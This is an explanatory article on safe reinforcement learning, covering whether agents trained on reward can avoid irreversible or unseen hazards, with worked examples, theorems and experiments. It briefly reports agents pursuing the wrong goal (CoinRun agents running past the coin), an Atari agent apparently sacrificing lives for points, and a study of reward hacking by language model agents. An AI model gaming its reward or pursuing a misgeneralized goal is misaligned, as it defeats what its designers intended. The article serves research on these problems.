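# Can reinforcement learning alone teach an AI system to avoid dangers it has never met?

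## What does it mean to learn safety from reward alone?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, which is high if the result was good and low if it was bad. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to high total reward more likely, so nobody has to show the agent the right action. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way.

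Learning from results is harder to defend when some of the results are disasters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of this problem. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake, and during training it can cross by a bridge that never moves. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower, so a cell that used to be safe may now be lava. A simulated agent that steps into the lava starts again, but a real robot could not, and it might face lava it had never touched or a different hazard altogether. Whether reward alone can teach an agent enough to stay safe there depends on what "alone" means and on how new the danger is. People who disagree about the answer have often meant different things by "alone" and "new".

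### The learning loop

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. The state is the situation at one moment. In a gridworld, it consists of the agent's position and the contents of the other cells. The agent takes an action, such as moving right. A transition rule then gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function returns a number. The agent observes the new state and acts again. In Leike and colleagues' grids, each step normally gives a reward of -1, while reaching the goal gives 50 and ends the episode, after which the world resets.

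The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, 50 points that arrive ten steps from now count as about 45.

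The agent cannot observe its future return, so many methods learn to estimate it. This estimate, called a value function, predicts how much future reward a state, or an action in a state, will bring. Model-free agents learn directly which actions lead to reward. Model-based agents also learn to predict what their actions will cause, and can check a plan against those predictions before acting on it.

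An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find out that another was better, so training algorithms also make it explore by trying other actions, often at random. In a video game this does no harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) remark in *Trial without Error* that researchers do not care if an Atari agent dies millions of times while mastering a game.

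### One penalty, step by step

The settings of a recent gridworld experiment show what a penalty does. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) the agent can move in four directions or stay put, the goal pays 50, a collision costs 50 and each step costs 1. Suppose that the agent keeps a table with one value for every pair of cell and action, that every entry starts at zero, and that stepping into lava counts as a collision. A standard model-free rule, Q-learning, changes one entry after each action:

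new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence. The experiment used 0.1, with γ at 0.99.

Now suppose the agent is in a cell with lava on its right, and it happens to move up first, onto ordinary floor. The reward is −1, the values in the next cell are all zero, and the entry for "up" becomes 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The entry for "right" is still zero, so the next time the agent is in this cell, the lava has a higher value than the safe move, because the agent has been penalized only for the safe move. Sooner or later it steps right. The reward is −50, the episode ends, there is no next-state value to add, and the entry becomes 0.1 × (−50) = −5. A second fall takes it to −9.5 and a third to −13.55.

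After one fall, "right" ranks last among the actions for that cell. But the agent had to fall to learn this, and it will fall again as it explores. The experiment's exploration rate was 0.5. If that means the agent picks at random among its five actions half of the time, it will still step into the lava on one in ten visits to that cell. The fall also teaches it nothing about other cells. If there is more lava across the room, the table entries for moves into it are still zero.

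Larger systems replace the table with a function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its weights) apply to many states at once. In a toy version with a single weight w, the value of a move is w if the cell ahead is red and zero otherwise. The same fall now sets w to −5, which lowers the value of every move into a red cell to −5, including cells the agent has never been near. The agent has therefore learned about lava it has not touched, but a move into a pool of green acid still has a value of zero.

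The toy example is also somewhat easier than the real problem, because its designer chose redness as the feature to use. A neural network has to find such features during training, and when the layout never changes, reward does little to favor the right one. For example, "keep off red cells" and "go up two, then right five" can earn exactly the same score as long as the bridge stays in the same place.

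### Alone in what sense?

In the strictest sense, learning safety from reward alone means RL from scratch, in which an untrained system has no human data and learns only from its own actions and their rewards. García and Fernández note that most RL algorithms begin with no outside knowledge of the task. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also begins without such knowledge, but it can ask for help. Even in RL from scratch, a person has usually written the reward function, so it already reflects some human judgement about what is bad.

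A looser meaning lets people take part, as long as they influence the agent through its environment or its reward. The two meanings are easily confused, sometimes within one paper. Saunders and colleagues write that RL alone is insufficient for safety, referring to model-free agents without prior knowledge. Yet the "RL only" agent in their experiments receives heavy penalties for actions that a human overseer has classed as catastrophic, so it has a teacher of a sort, though no one stops it from taking those actions. The looser meaning also makes the hypothesis that reward is enough to produce general intelligence a good deal more plausible, since a rich environment can contain people who teach.

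Another case is RL on a pretrained model, which has already learned from human text or other human data. This includes language models that developers train further with RL. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses Leike and colleagues' gridworlds with language model agents. A language model has processed many sentences about lava and drowning before its first move, so if it keeps out of the water, the reward in the grid may have had nothing to do with it. Anyone who credits RL with the result needs to show what the model would have done without RL.

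### How new is the danger?

The word "safe" is similarly ambiguous. García and Fernández define safe RL as learning policies that perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers safety during learning, safety during deployment, or both, which are very different tasks.

One task is to avoid catastrophes during learning itself. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad or irreversible that it must not happen even once, though researchers define it differently. For Plaut and colleagues, it is an error that nothing later can repair, just as good driving cannot make up for an earlier crash. Saunders and colleagues let the human overseer decide what counts as a catastrophe. The overseer may tolerate a learner that drives slowly but not one that hits a pedestrian, even on the first day. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean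 Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) uses a weaker standard, under which catastrophes are states that a good policy should visit "rarely or never". This standard is too weak for fatal crashes because it allows them to happen rarely.

Leike and colleagues also made a test for this job. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, both during and after learning. At every step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water in addition to the reward.

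Avoiding a known hazard in a new place is a different problem, because the agent can first make its mistakes somewhere harmless. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their agent trains in simulation on a limited set of 5 × 5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal, and can touch the lava any number of times. Then it gets a single attempt at a grid it has not seen, where only the layout is different. The agent may fail this test by running out of time, but it must not touch the lava.

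A hazard is new if nothing of its type appeared in training, like the acid in the toy example. Plaut and colleagues argue that agents with a wide enough range of uses will inevitably meet novel situations after deployment, however careful their laboratory training.

It can be hard to tell a new kind of danger from a familiar one in a new place. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses lava in three colours, of which 94% is red, 5% blue and 1% purple. It treats the lava on each tile, rather than each colour, as an entirely different mistake, as different as a dog in front of a car and a patch of ice. The agent also cannot see the lava, so it cannot apply what it learns on one tile to another. A claim that an agent avoided an "unseen" danger therefore means little unless we know what that danger had in common with the ones in training.

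Researchers worked on parts of this problem long before anyone called AI safety a field. García and Fernández's survey covers methods from 1994 that rank policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, but they worried about scale, because a designer can write a rule for a helicopter that flies too close to the ground but would struggle to list everything that might go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

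The same list included distributional shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Safe exploration corresponds to the demand that the system cause no catastrophe while learning. Distributional shift covers both new places and new kinds of hazard, which may be one reason people so often discuss the two kinds of novelty as a single problem.

### Predicting a result and judging it

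To avoid a danger before touching it, an agent needs to know both what an action will cause and that the result is bad. A Markov decision process represents these separately, the first in the transition rule and the second in the reward function. The −5 in the table merges them into one number, which records that going right from this cell turned out badly but not why.

An agent can know which outcomes are bad without being able to predict which actions lead to them, and vice versa. Kenton and colleagues also tested agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent can jump and land in lava a few steps later, unable to change course in the air. Such an agent may have ample experience that lava is bad and still fail to foresee that a particular jump will end there. Conversely, a robot with an excellent physical model might predict that its arm will land on somebody's hand and go ahead,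 because none of its past penalties involved hands.

An agent can learn a good deal about cause and effect from harmless experience, by pushing things and recording where they go. Learning which results are bad is harder to do safely, because the agent may do damage in finding out. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

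All this assumes that the reward function is right. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem when the agent's reward matches what its designers want, and a specification problem when it does not. The lava lake and the island are both robustness problems, because the penalty exists and the difficulty is acting on it in time. If the reward function left out lava, falling in more often would not teach the agent to avoid it.

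An agent can also get both kinds of knowledge from sources other than its own trial and error. A prior is knowledge or bias that an agent has before it begins to learn from its own experience. It need not come from a person. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) derived one by identifying actions that were consistently undesirable across tasks the agent had already learned. A demonstration is a record of a person or another controller doing the task. It shows what safe behaviour looks like, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. An instruction states the danger or the rule in words, such as "lava destroys robots, so stay off it", and helps only an agent that can already connect those words to what it observes.

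## Why can trial and error not teach about a mistake that cannot be undone?

The gridworld agent learned to stay out of a lava cell by stepping into it. It could use that lesson only because the simulation then returned it to the start. If the agent cannot recover from its first fall, the penalty comes too late to change what it does. A short argument with two actions shows that no learning algorithm can solve this problem without a further assumption.

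### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the argument the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent can take one of two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes. Marcus Hutter described the same problem much earlier, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), with an agent whose first output fixes every later reward at either 1 or 0.

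The proof compares two worlds. In world A, going left leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 on each of the next 1,000 steps, and going right leads to Hell, which gives 0. In world B, left and right are swapped. The worlds look the same at the start, so an algorithm has to choose in the same way in both. If it goes left, it gets 1,000 in A and nothing in B. If it tosses a fair coin, it gets 500 on average in either world, which is 500 less than an agent that knew which way led to Heaven. A biased coin makes the result worse in one of the worlds. A longer run increases the average shortfall, which reaches 500,000 over a million steps. The agent finds out which world it is in as soon as it has acted, but by then it can no longer change the outcome.

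In the basic problem, the agent has no careful option, because refusing to go left means going right. We could add a third action, waiting, which gives a reward of 0.3 a step and keeps both other actions available. An agent that waits forever never ends up in Hell, though it forgoes 700 points in both worlds. For a surgical robot, that may well be worth it. But the agent has to know beforehand that waiting is harmless, and trial and error cannot teach it that either. For example, a car that stops whenever it is unsure is safe in a car park but not on a level crossing. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 a step for as long as it repeats one action, and 0 forever once it takes the other. Sticking to the familiar action is perfect there, but in the mirror-image world it ruins the agent on its first step.

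An agent that always tries what it has not tried does no better. It will reach Heaven in one world and Hell in the other, and if it faces ten such choices at even odds, it will get through all of them about once in a thousand attempts. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, an unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

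Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward it earned and what a reference policy would have earned. The reference is often the best possible policy, or the policy of a mentor, a person or system the agent can ask what to do. The usual aim is for the average regret per step to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. This is impossible in Heaven or Hell, but many published algorithms have this guarantee because their designers assumed that every mistake can be undone.

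One way to make this assumption is to reset the agent. Training consists of episodes, and the world returns to its starting state after each one. The agent can go left in one episode and right in the next, so it loses only one episode to Hell before it knows which way to go. This describes a video game fairly well. But Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to learn in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration. Entering traps is fine in a simulator, but it is unacceptable when flying a spaceship or operating on a patient if the simulator leaves out details that matter.

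Another way is to assume that the agent can always return to any state it has left. Researchers call a Markov decision process communicating if some policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time. The diameter is the expected time of the quickest route between the two states that are farthest apart. An empty 5 × 5 grid has a diameter of 8, the number of moves between opposite corners. If we add one lava cell with no way out, the diameter becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) states the assumption that it is always possible to recover from taking a wrong action once. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) calls the communicating assumption "fairly standard".

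Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge and does not require every state to be reachable. Their examples are states that the agent can never get into, such as a wall in the game Breakout with a hole in the middle and every other brick in place. The result is less general than it looks, because the agent must still start in a region where it can return to any state it leaves. The guarantee therefore does not cover states that the agent can enter but never leave.

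A milder assumption is that the agent can always get back to a high level of reward. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, observe that learning does not require the agent to return to the same state. A robot that has scratched its paint cannot undo the scratch, but it can go on getting as much reward as before. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still within reach after any finite series of actions. For an agent to achieve that average reliably, they also require recovery to be fast enough that the reward permanently lost after k bad actions grows more slowly than k. These conditions fit many jobs and allow a good deal of permanent damage, but they still exclude Hell.

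Finally, one can redefine regret by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its present state on. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because no agent could earn reward there. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter discusses a measure of this kind, which counts the fatal first choice as one wrong decision instead of a lifetime of lost reward. He considers this fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That seems right as a judgement of the agent, but it does not make the people in the car any safer.

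### Average risk and total risk

Even an agent that can learn a great deal before anything goes wrong needs a very low risk of catastrophe on each step, because small risks add up over many steps. Suppose the risk on each step is 1 in 1,000, given that the agent has avoided catastrophe so far. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving the first 1,000 steps, it would have to reduce the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

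In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff on each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs instead of their sum.

The same arithmetic shows the difference between two standards for regret. Regret is sublinear if the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average per step goes to zero. It is subconstant if the total itself goes to zero as T grows. The table compares three agents whose risk per step depends on the length of the run, assuming that the reference policy never causes a catastrophe and that regret is the sum of the agent's risks.

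| Risk on each step | Sum of the risks | Chance of surviving a run of 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving a run of 1,000,000 steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | practically zero | practically zero | sublinear |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% | sublinear |
| 1/(T√T) | 1/√T | 97% | 99.9% | sublinear and subconstant |

All three agents have an average risk that falls toward zero, but two of them are still too risky to rely on. The 0.999 agent on a run of 1,000 steps is in the middle row. The sublinear standard works well for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that wastes 1,000 steps out of a million has done well, but a thousand fatal crashes in a million trips would be unacceptable.

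Subconstant regret means that total regret approaches zero as the length of the run, T, increases, even though the total cannot fall during any one run because risks add up. An agent with a million steps ahead must therefore take much smaller risks on each step than an agent with a thousand, so Plaut and colleagues set their algorithm's caution according to T. An agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate, as the Q-learning agent did, cannot meet this standard if exploration can kill it.

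### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a modest aim for the agent is ruinous. Under this aim, the agent need not match the best policy from the beginning, as long as it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

Asymptotic optimality formalizes this aim. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero. In the weak version, the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. Both versions require this in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include worlds with traps, without resets, or with rules that change over time. An agent stuck in a trap still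 meets the definition, because no agent could do better from there.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action may have a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-perfect reward forever. The assumption allows good futures, so "heaven" here is more demanding than it was in the two-action problem. If an agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 any given event will either happen or become inaccessible. This means the agent is either destroyed or loses every real opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The result for weakly optimal agents is nearly the same, except that rare opportunities may remain.

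The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out that a dangerous action will lead to perfect reward. Suppose the agent overtakes on a blind bend ten times and then never again. Everything it has observed fits the real world, but also fits a hypothetical world that is identical up to the eleventh attempt and gives perfect reward forever after that. The hypothetical world is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too, which it cannot be if it never makes the eleventh attempt. Because the agent cannot tell which world it is in, it has to make the eleventh attempt in the real one as well. The same reasoning forces a twelfth attempt, and so on without end. The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already received near-perfect reward would have nothing to gain from the hypothetical world.

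If each attempt carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. If the opportunity keeps arising, the chance of survival approaches zero.

Cohen and colleagues call that last case incapacitation. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only if it also lost many other abilities, and they compare such an agent to a patient whom a mental hospital does not trust with a pen. The label does not always fit, and they note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. In a world with no serious dangers, the theorem still holds, but its conclusion is no cause for concern.

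The theorem also gives no timescale. It describes the limiting behavior of an agent that treats every computable world as possible, which no robot or language model does. Cohen and colleagues showed the mechanism in a small experiment. They placed three agents with proofs of asymptotic optimality in a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. All three explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, which left its exploring to a guide that knew where the traps were, avoided them. Twenty simulated runs are weak evidence about practical systems, but the theorem is a good reason to think that eventually learning to act optimally is the wrong standard for an agent that can be destroyed.

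### What the argument leaves open

These results show that no algorithm is guaranteed to do well in every world, but one may still do well in ours. The two actions in Heaven or Hell have no features and no likeness to anything the agent has met, while real dangers usually have some of both. The argument is decisive for an agent that learns by RL from scratch and faces a new kind of hazard with no warning signs. In other cases, the outcome depends on which further assumption holds.

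An agent could first make its mistakes in a setting where they do no permanent harm. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to arrange a child's surroundings so that it may break an arm but not its neck. By the time the child leaves home, it should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. This approach assumes that the protected setting teaches the agent enough to recognise dangers outside it, including those it did not meet there.

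The agent may also avoid a new danger because it resembles a known one. If it has learned that one red cell burns, it can avoid the next red cell without touching it. This works only if the things the agent treats as similar are similarly dangerous, so it fails if the next pool of lava looks like carpet. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under an assumption of this kind, an agent that seldom asks its mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

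Near misses are a more promising source of knowledge for learning from reward. Plaut and colleagues remark that someone who survives a bad bout of food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, though they add that their model does not capture this. Such learning assumes that small harms come before large ones and look like them. A faulty cable may give a mild shock before a fatal one, but a person can walk off a cliff without having had a smaller fall first.

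The remaining option is a good prior, which Kosoy considers the only solution. Kosoy adds that for any task a person can perform, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. A prior lets an agent disregard some conceivable worlds and decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of one half that it will never give a reward. Trying this second action on the first step has an expected value of at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it stops trying. This agent is not asymptotically optimal, which is why exploration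 need not destroy it.

The agent's safety then depends on whether its prior is right about the danger, and a prior that predicts danger is not necessarily safe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, even a foolish one such as sitting still or driving on the wrong side of the road. This prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. The agent will then stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never gathers the evidence that would show the predicted danger isn't real.

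## Does an agent punished by one hazard avoid it in a new place?

An agent can make its first mistakes harmlessly in a simulator, but this helps only if it still avoids the danger outside the simulator. Kenton and colleagues tested the easiest version of this problem with their lava grids, where only the layout changes. Their agents, trained from scratch with RL, often walked into the lava in new layouts.

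### Lava on an unseen map

The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for touching the lava, and got nothing if it ran out of time after 50 steps. In one version it saw the whole 5 × 5 map, while in another it saw only the 3 × 3 block around it and had to uncover the rest by moving. Each agent trained for a million episodes on a fixed set of maps. The researchers then switched off learning for the test.

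The basic agent was a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. These agents could perform perfectly on their training maps and still enter the lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. Seeing the whole map helped them find the goal but made little difference to how often they hit the lava. That makes sense, because the 3 × 3 view already shows every cell the agent could step into next.

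Two additions made the agents much safer. The first was an ensemble of nine networks that started from different random weights and trained separately, with the agent acting on their average estimate. In one state that Kenton and colleagues show, one of the nine networks would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average favored a different action. The second was a blocker, a separate network that learned from the agent's training record which actions had ended in lava. If the blocker rated the agent's preferred action as too dangerous, it checked the next best one, and if no action passed, it ended the episode. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new maps than the agent without one, perhaps because the blocker rejected too many actions. But the blocker learned from the same falls into lava as the agent, so the training record already contained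 useful information about danger that the basic agent had not learned.

All the lava in the test was the same red lava as in training, so the experiment tested whether an agent avoids a known hazard in a new place. An agent that passed might still have walked into an unfamiliar hazard, such as green acid.

### A step and a jump

The same remedies helped much less in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents trained on each set barely reduced deaths on new levels, with a slight improvement for the smallest set.

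They suspect that the delay between action and harm explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal move is always a step into an adjacent lava cell, while in CoinRun it is a jump that the agent cannot correct in mid-air. A blocker that recognises only the last action before the harm is useless in CoinRun, because by then every action ends in lava. The agent has to recognise the danger when it takes off, and that danger depends on the width of the gap, the height of the platform and the agent's speed. A few levels cover these combinations much less well than a few grids cover the case of lava in an adjacent cell.

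The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since CoinRun also involved a different learning algorithm, more complicated images and a different reward. The researchers counted only landing in lava as a catastrophe, but an agent lost 5 points for that and 5 for running out of time, so the penalty gave it no more reason to avoid lava than to avoid a harmless failure.

Disagreement within the ensemble was still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues used the average and spread of the five value estimates to predict whether the agent was about to hit lava. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the spread improved predictions one step ahead, but by then it is too late for an agent that is already in the air. The spread helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels.

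### How many training maps are enough?

Kenton and colleagues deliberately studied small training sets, and agents can do far better with more maps. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used mazes in which some objects gave positive rewards and others negative ones, with a maximum score of 2.1. Every type of agent in the table below reached that maximum on its training mazes. The table shows their scores on new mazes of the simplest kind.

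| Number of training mazes | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so what it learns about an object in one corner carries over to the rest of the image. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position and has to relearn much of this for each one. Kenton and colleagues used fully connected networks in their grids, so part of the failure after 1,000 maps may be due to the network rather than to learning from reward.

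The perfect score in the last row could hide an occasional collision, because it is an average over the three best agents, rounded to one decimal place. Zhang and colleagues also showed that agents can score almost perfectly in training by memorizing the mazes. They decided at random whether each object in a training maze was good or bad, which left nothing general to learn. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on them, but scored below zero on new ones.

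Agents need at least as many levels in other games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on old ones, though larger networks generalized better. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a sizeable gap between old and new levels even after 20,000 levels in mazes where the agent saw only its surroundings. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) points out that an agent that no longer memorizes single levels can still overfit to the kind of level that the generator produces.

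### The right skill and the wrong goal

In the standard version of the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this version and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

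An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent was correctly rewarded only for getting the coin. But going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, and going right is apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the agent's value estimates. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

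The agent's ability to dodge obstacles seems to have carried over, while its pursuit of the coin did not, because the training levels varied a great deal and put obstacles in many places but the coin in only one. If so, an agent could also learn the wrong lesson from a hazard that always appears in the same place or the same colour during training. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent with the same preference for colour over shape might avoid a new object because it is the colour of lava and walk into lava of another colour, though nobody tested this with a hazard.

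The right kind of variety in training helps considerably. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere. Mazes required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

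A few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the coin is out of place in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin and fails on all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave the error in place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In two of their three maze games, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals, while 1% was enough in the third.

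Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that ignores misplaced cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is misplaced, so the training program picks such levels more often. In one game, this corrected the error when only 1% of the original levels were informative. But in the most complex game, one regret-based method did worse than random selection because it estimated the best possible score badly. The approach also assumes that the designer can generate the informative levels and that the reward is correct in them, and neither assumption is safe for a danger nobody has thought of.

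### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A danger may be rare in training because the agent has learned to avoid it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* describes how an agent can repeatedly learn to avoid a danger, forget why, and have to learn again by getting hurt.

In the table from the toy example, the entry for a lava cell stays at −5 until the agent tries that move again. But in a neural network, training on one situation also changes the estimates for others. A deep Q-network usually learns from a buffer of recent experience. If the buffer holds 10,000 steps and the agent has avoided lava for longer than that, its training examples no longer include a fall, so nothing stops the estimated value of stepping into lava from drifting upwards. Keeping every experience only slows this drift, because falls become a steadily smaller share of the data.

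The paper demonstrates this with a game simple enough to solve by hand. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge at the top. The agent soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began always moving right and kept dying periodically. Agents that balanced a pole on a cart also kept having accidents at a constant rate. Such forgetting affects only agents that continue to learn, so it cannot explain the deaths on Kenton and colleagues' test maps. It matters most for machines meant to improve while in use. Saunders and colleagues also encountered forgetting in an experiment with Pong.

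The proposed cure is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states, and half of its training examples always come from there, however long ago the last accident was. The agent then learns from a modified target:

reward + best value in the next state − λ × (estimated probability of catastrophe from the next state)

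The fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hill game it was 40, so the agent lost 20 points in a state with an estimated danger of 50%, while a step on the hill earned at most 1. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The penalty need not reduce reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time near danger, the agent loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005.

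But the fear model needs catastrophes to learn from, so it can prevent later accidents but not the first. Someone also has to tell the agent which states count as catastrophes, at least after they occur. The warning must also come early enough for the agent to recover. In the pole-balancing task, a warning only five steps before a fall was too late, so the researchers extended the period to 20 steps. On the Atari game Asteroids, the method reduced deaths and raised the score. On Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same, possibly because the agent had learned to sacrifice lives for points.

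### Training across many games

The most impressive evidence that varied training helps agents handle new tasks comes from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a computer generates the terrain, the objects and the rules of the game. After playing 700,000 different games, the agent earned some reward in every held-out evaluation task that a human could solve, and did well at Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek, which it had never played. RL on a fixed range of tasks had not achieved this. The training program had to keep adjusting the tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

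This is strong evidence that RL from scratch can produce behavior that carries over to new tasks, but weaker evidence about hazards. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent a formal description of its goal in each game, so, unlike the CoinRun agents, it did not have to guess from past rewards what to pursue. They use "catastrophic" failure to mean a task in which the agent earns no reward. A player hit by an opponent's tagging device is back in the game three seconds later. One of the agent's most useful general habits, experimenting until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state, would be dangerous near a cliff.

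Its successor, AdA, relied on experiment even more. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it in a version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Some rules are hidden, such as which objects turn into something else when they touch. AdA gets several trials at each new task and learns within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without changing its network's weights. The world resets between trials, but AdA remembers the earlier ones, so if combining the wrong objects ruins one trial, it can use what it learned in the next. AdA can therefore cope with rules it has never met, provided somebody resets the world after its mistakes.

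### Tests since 2025

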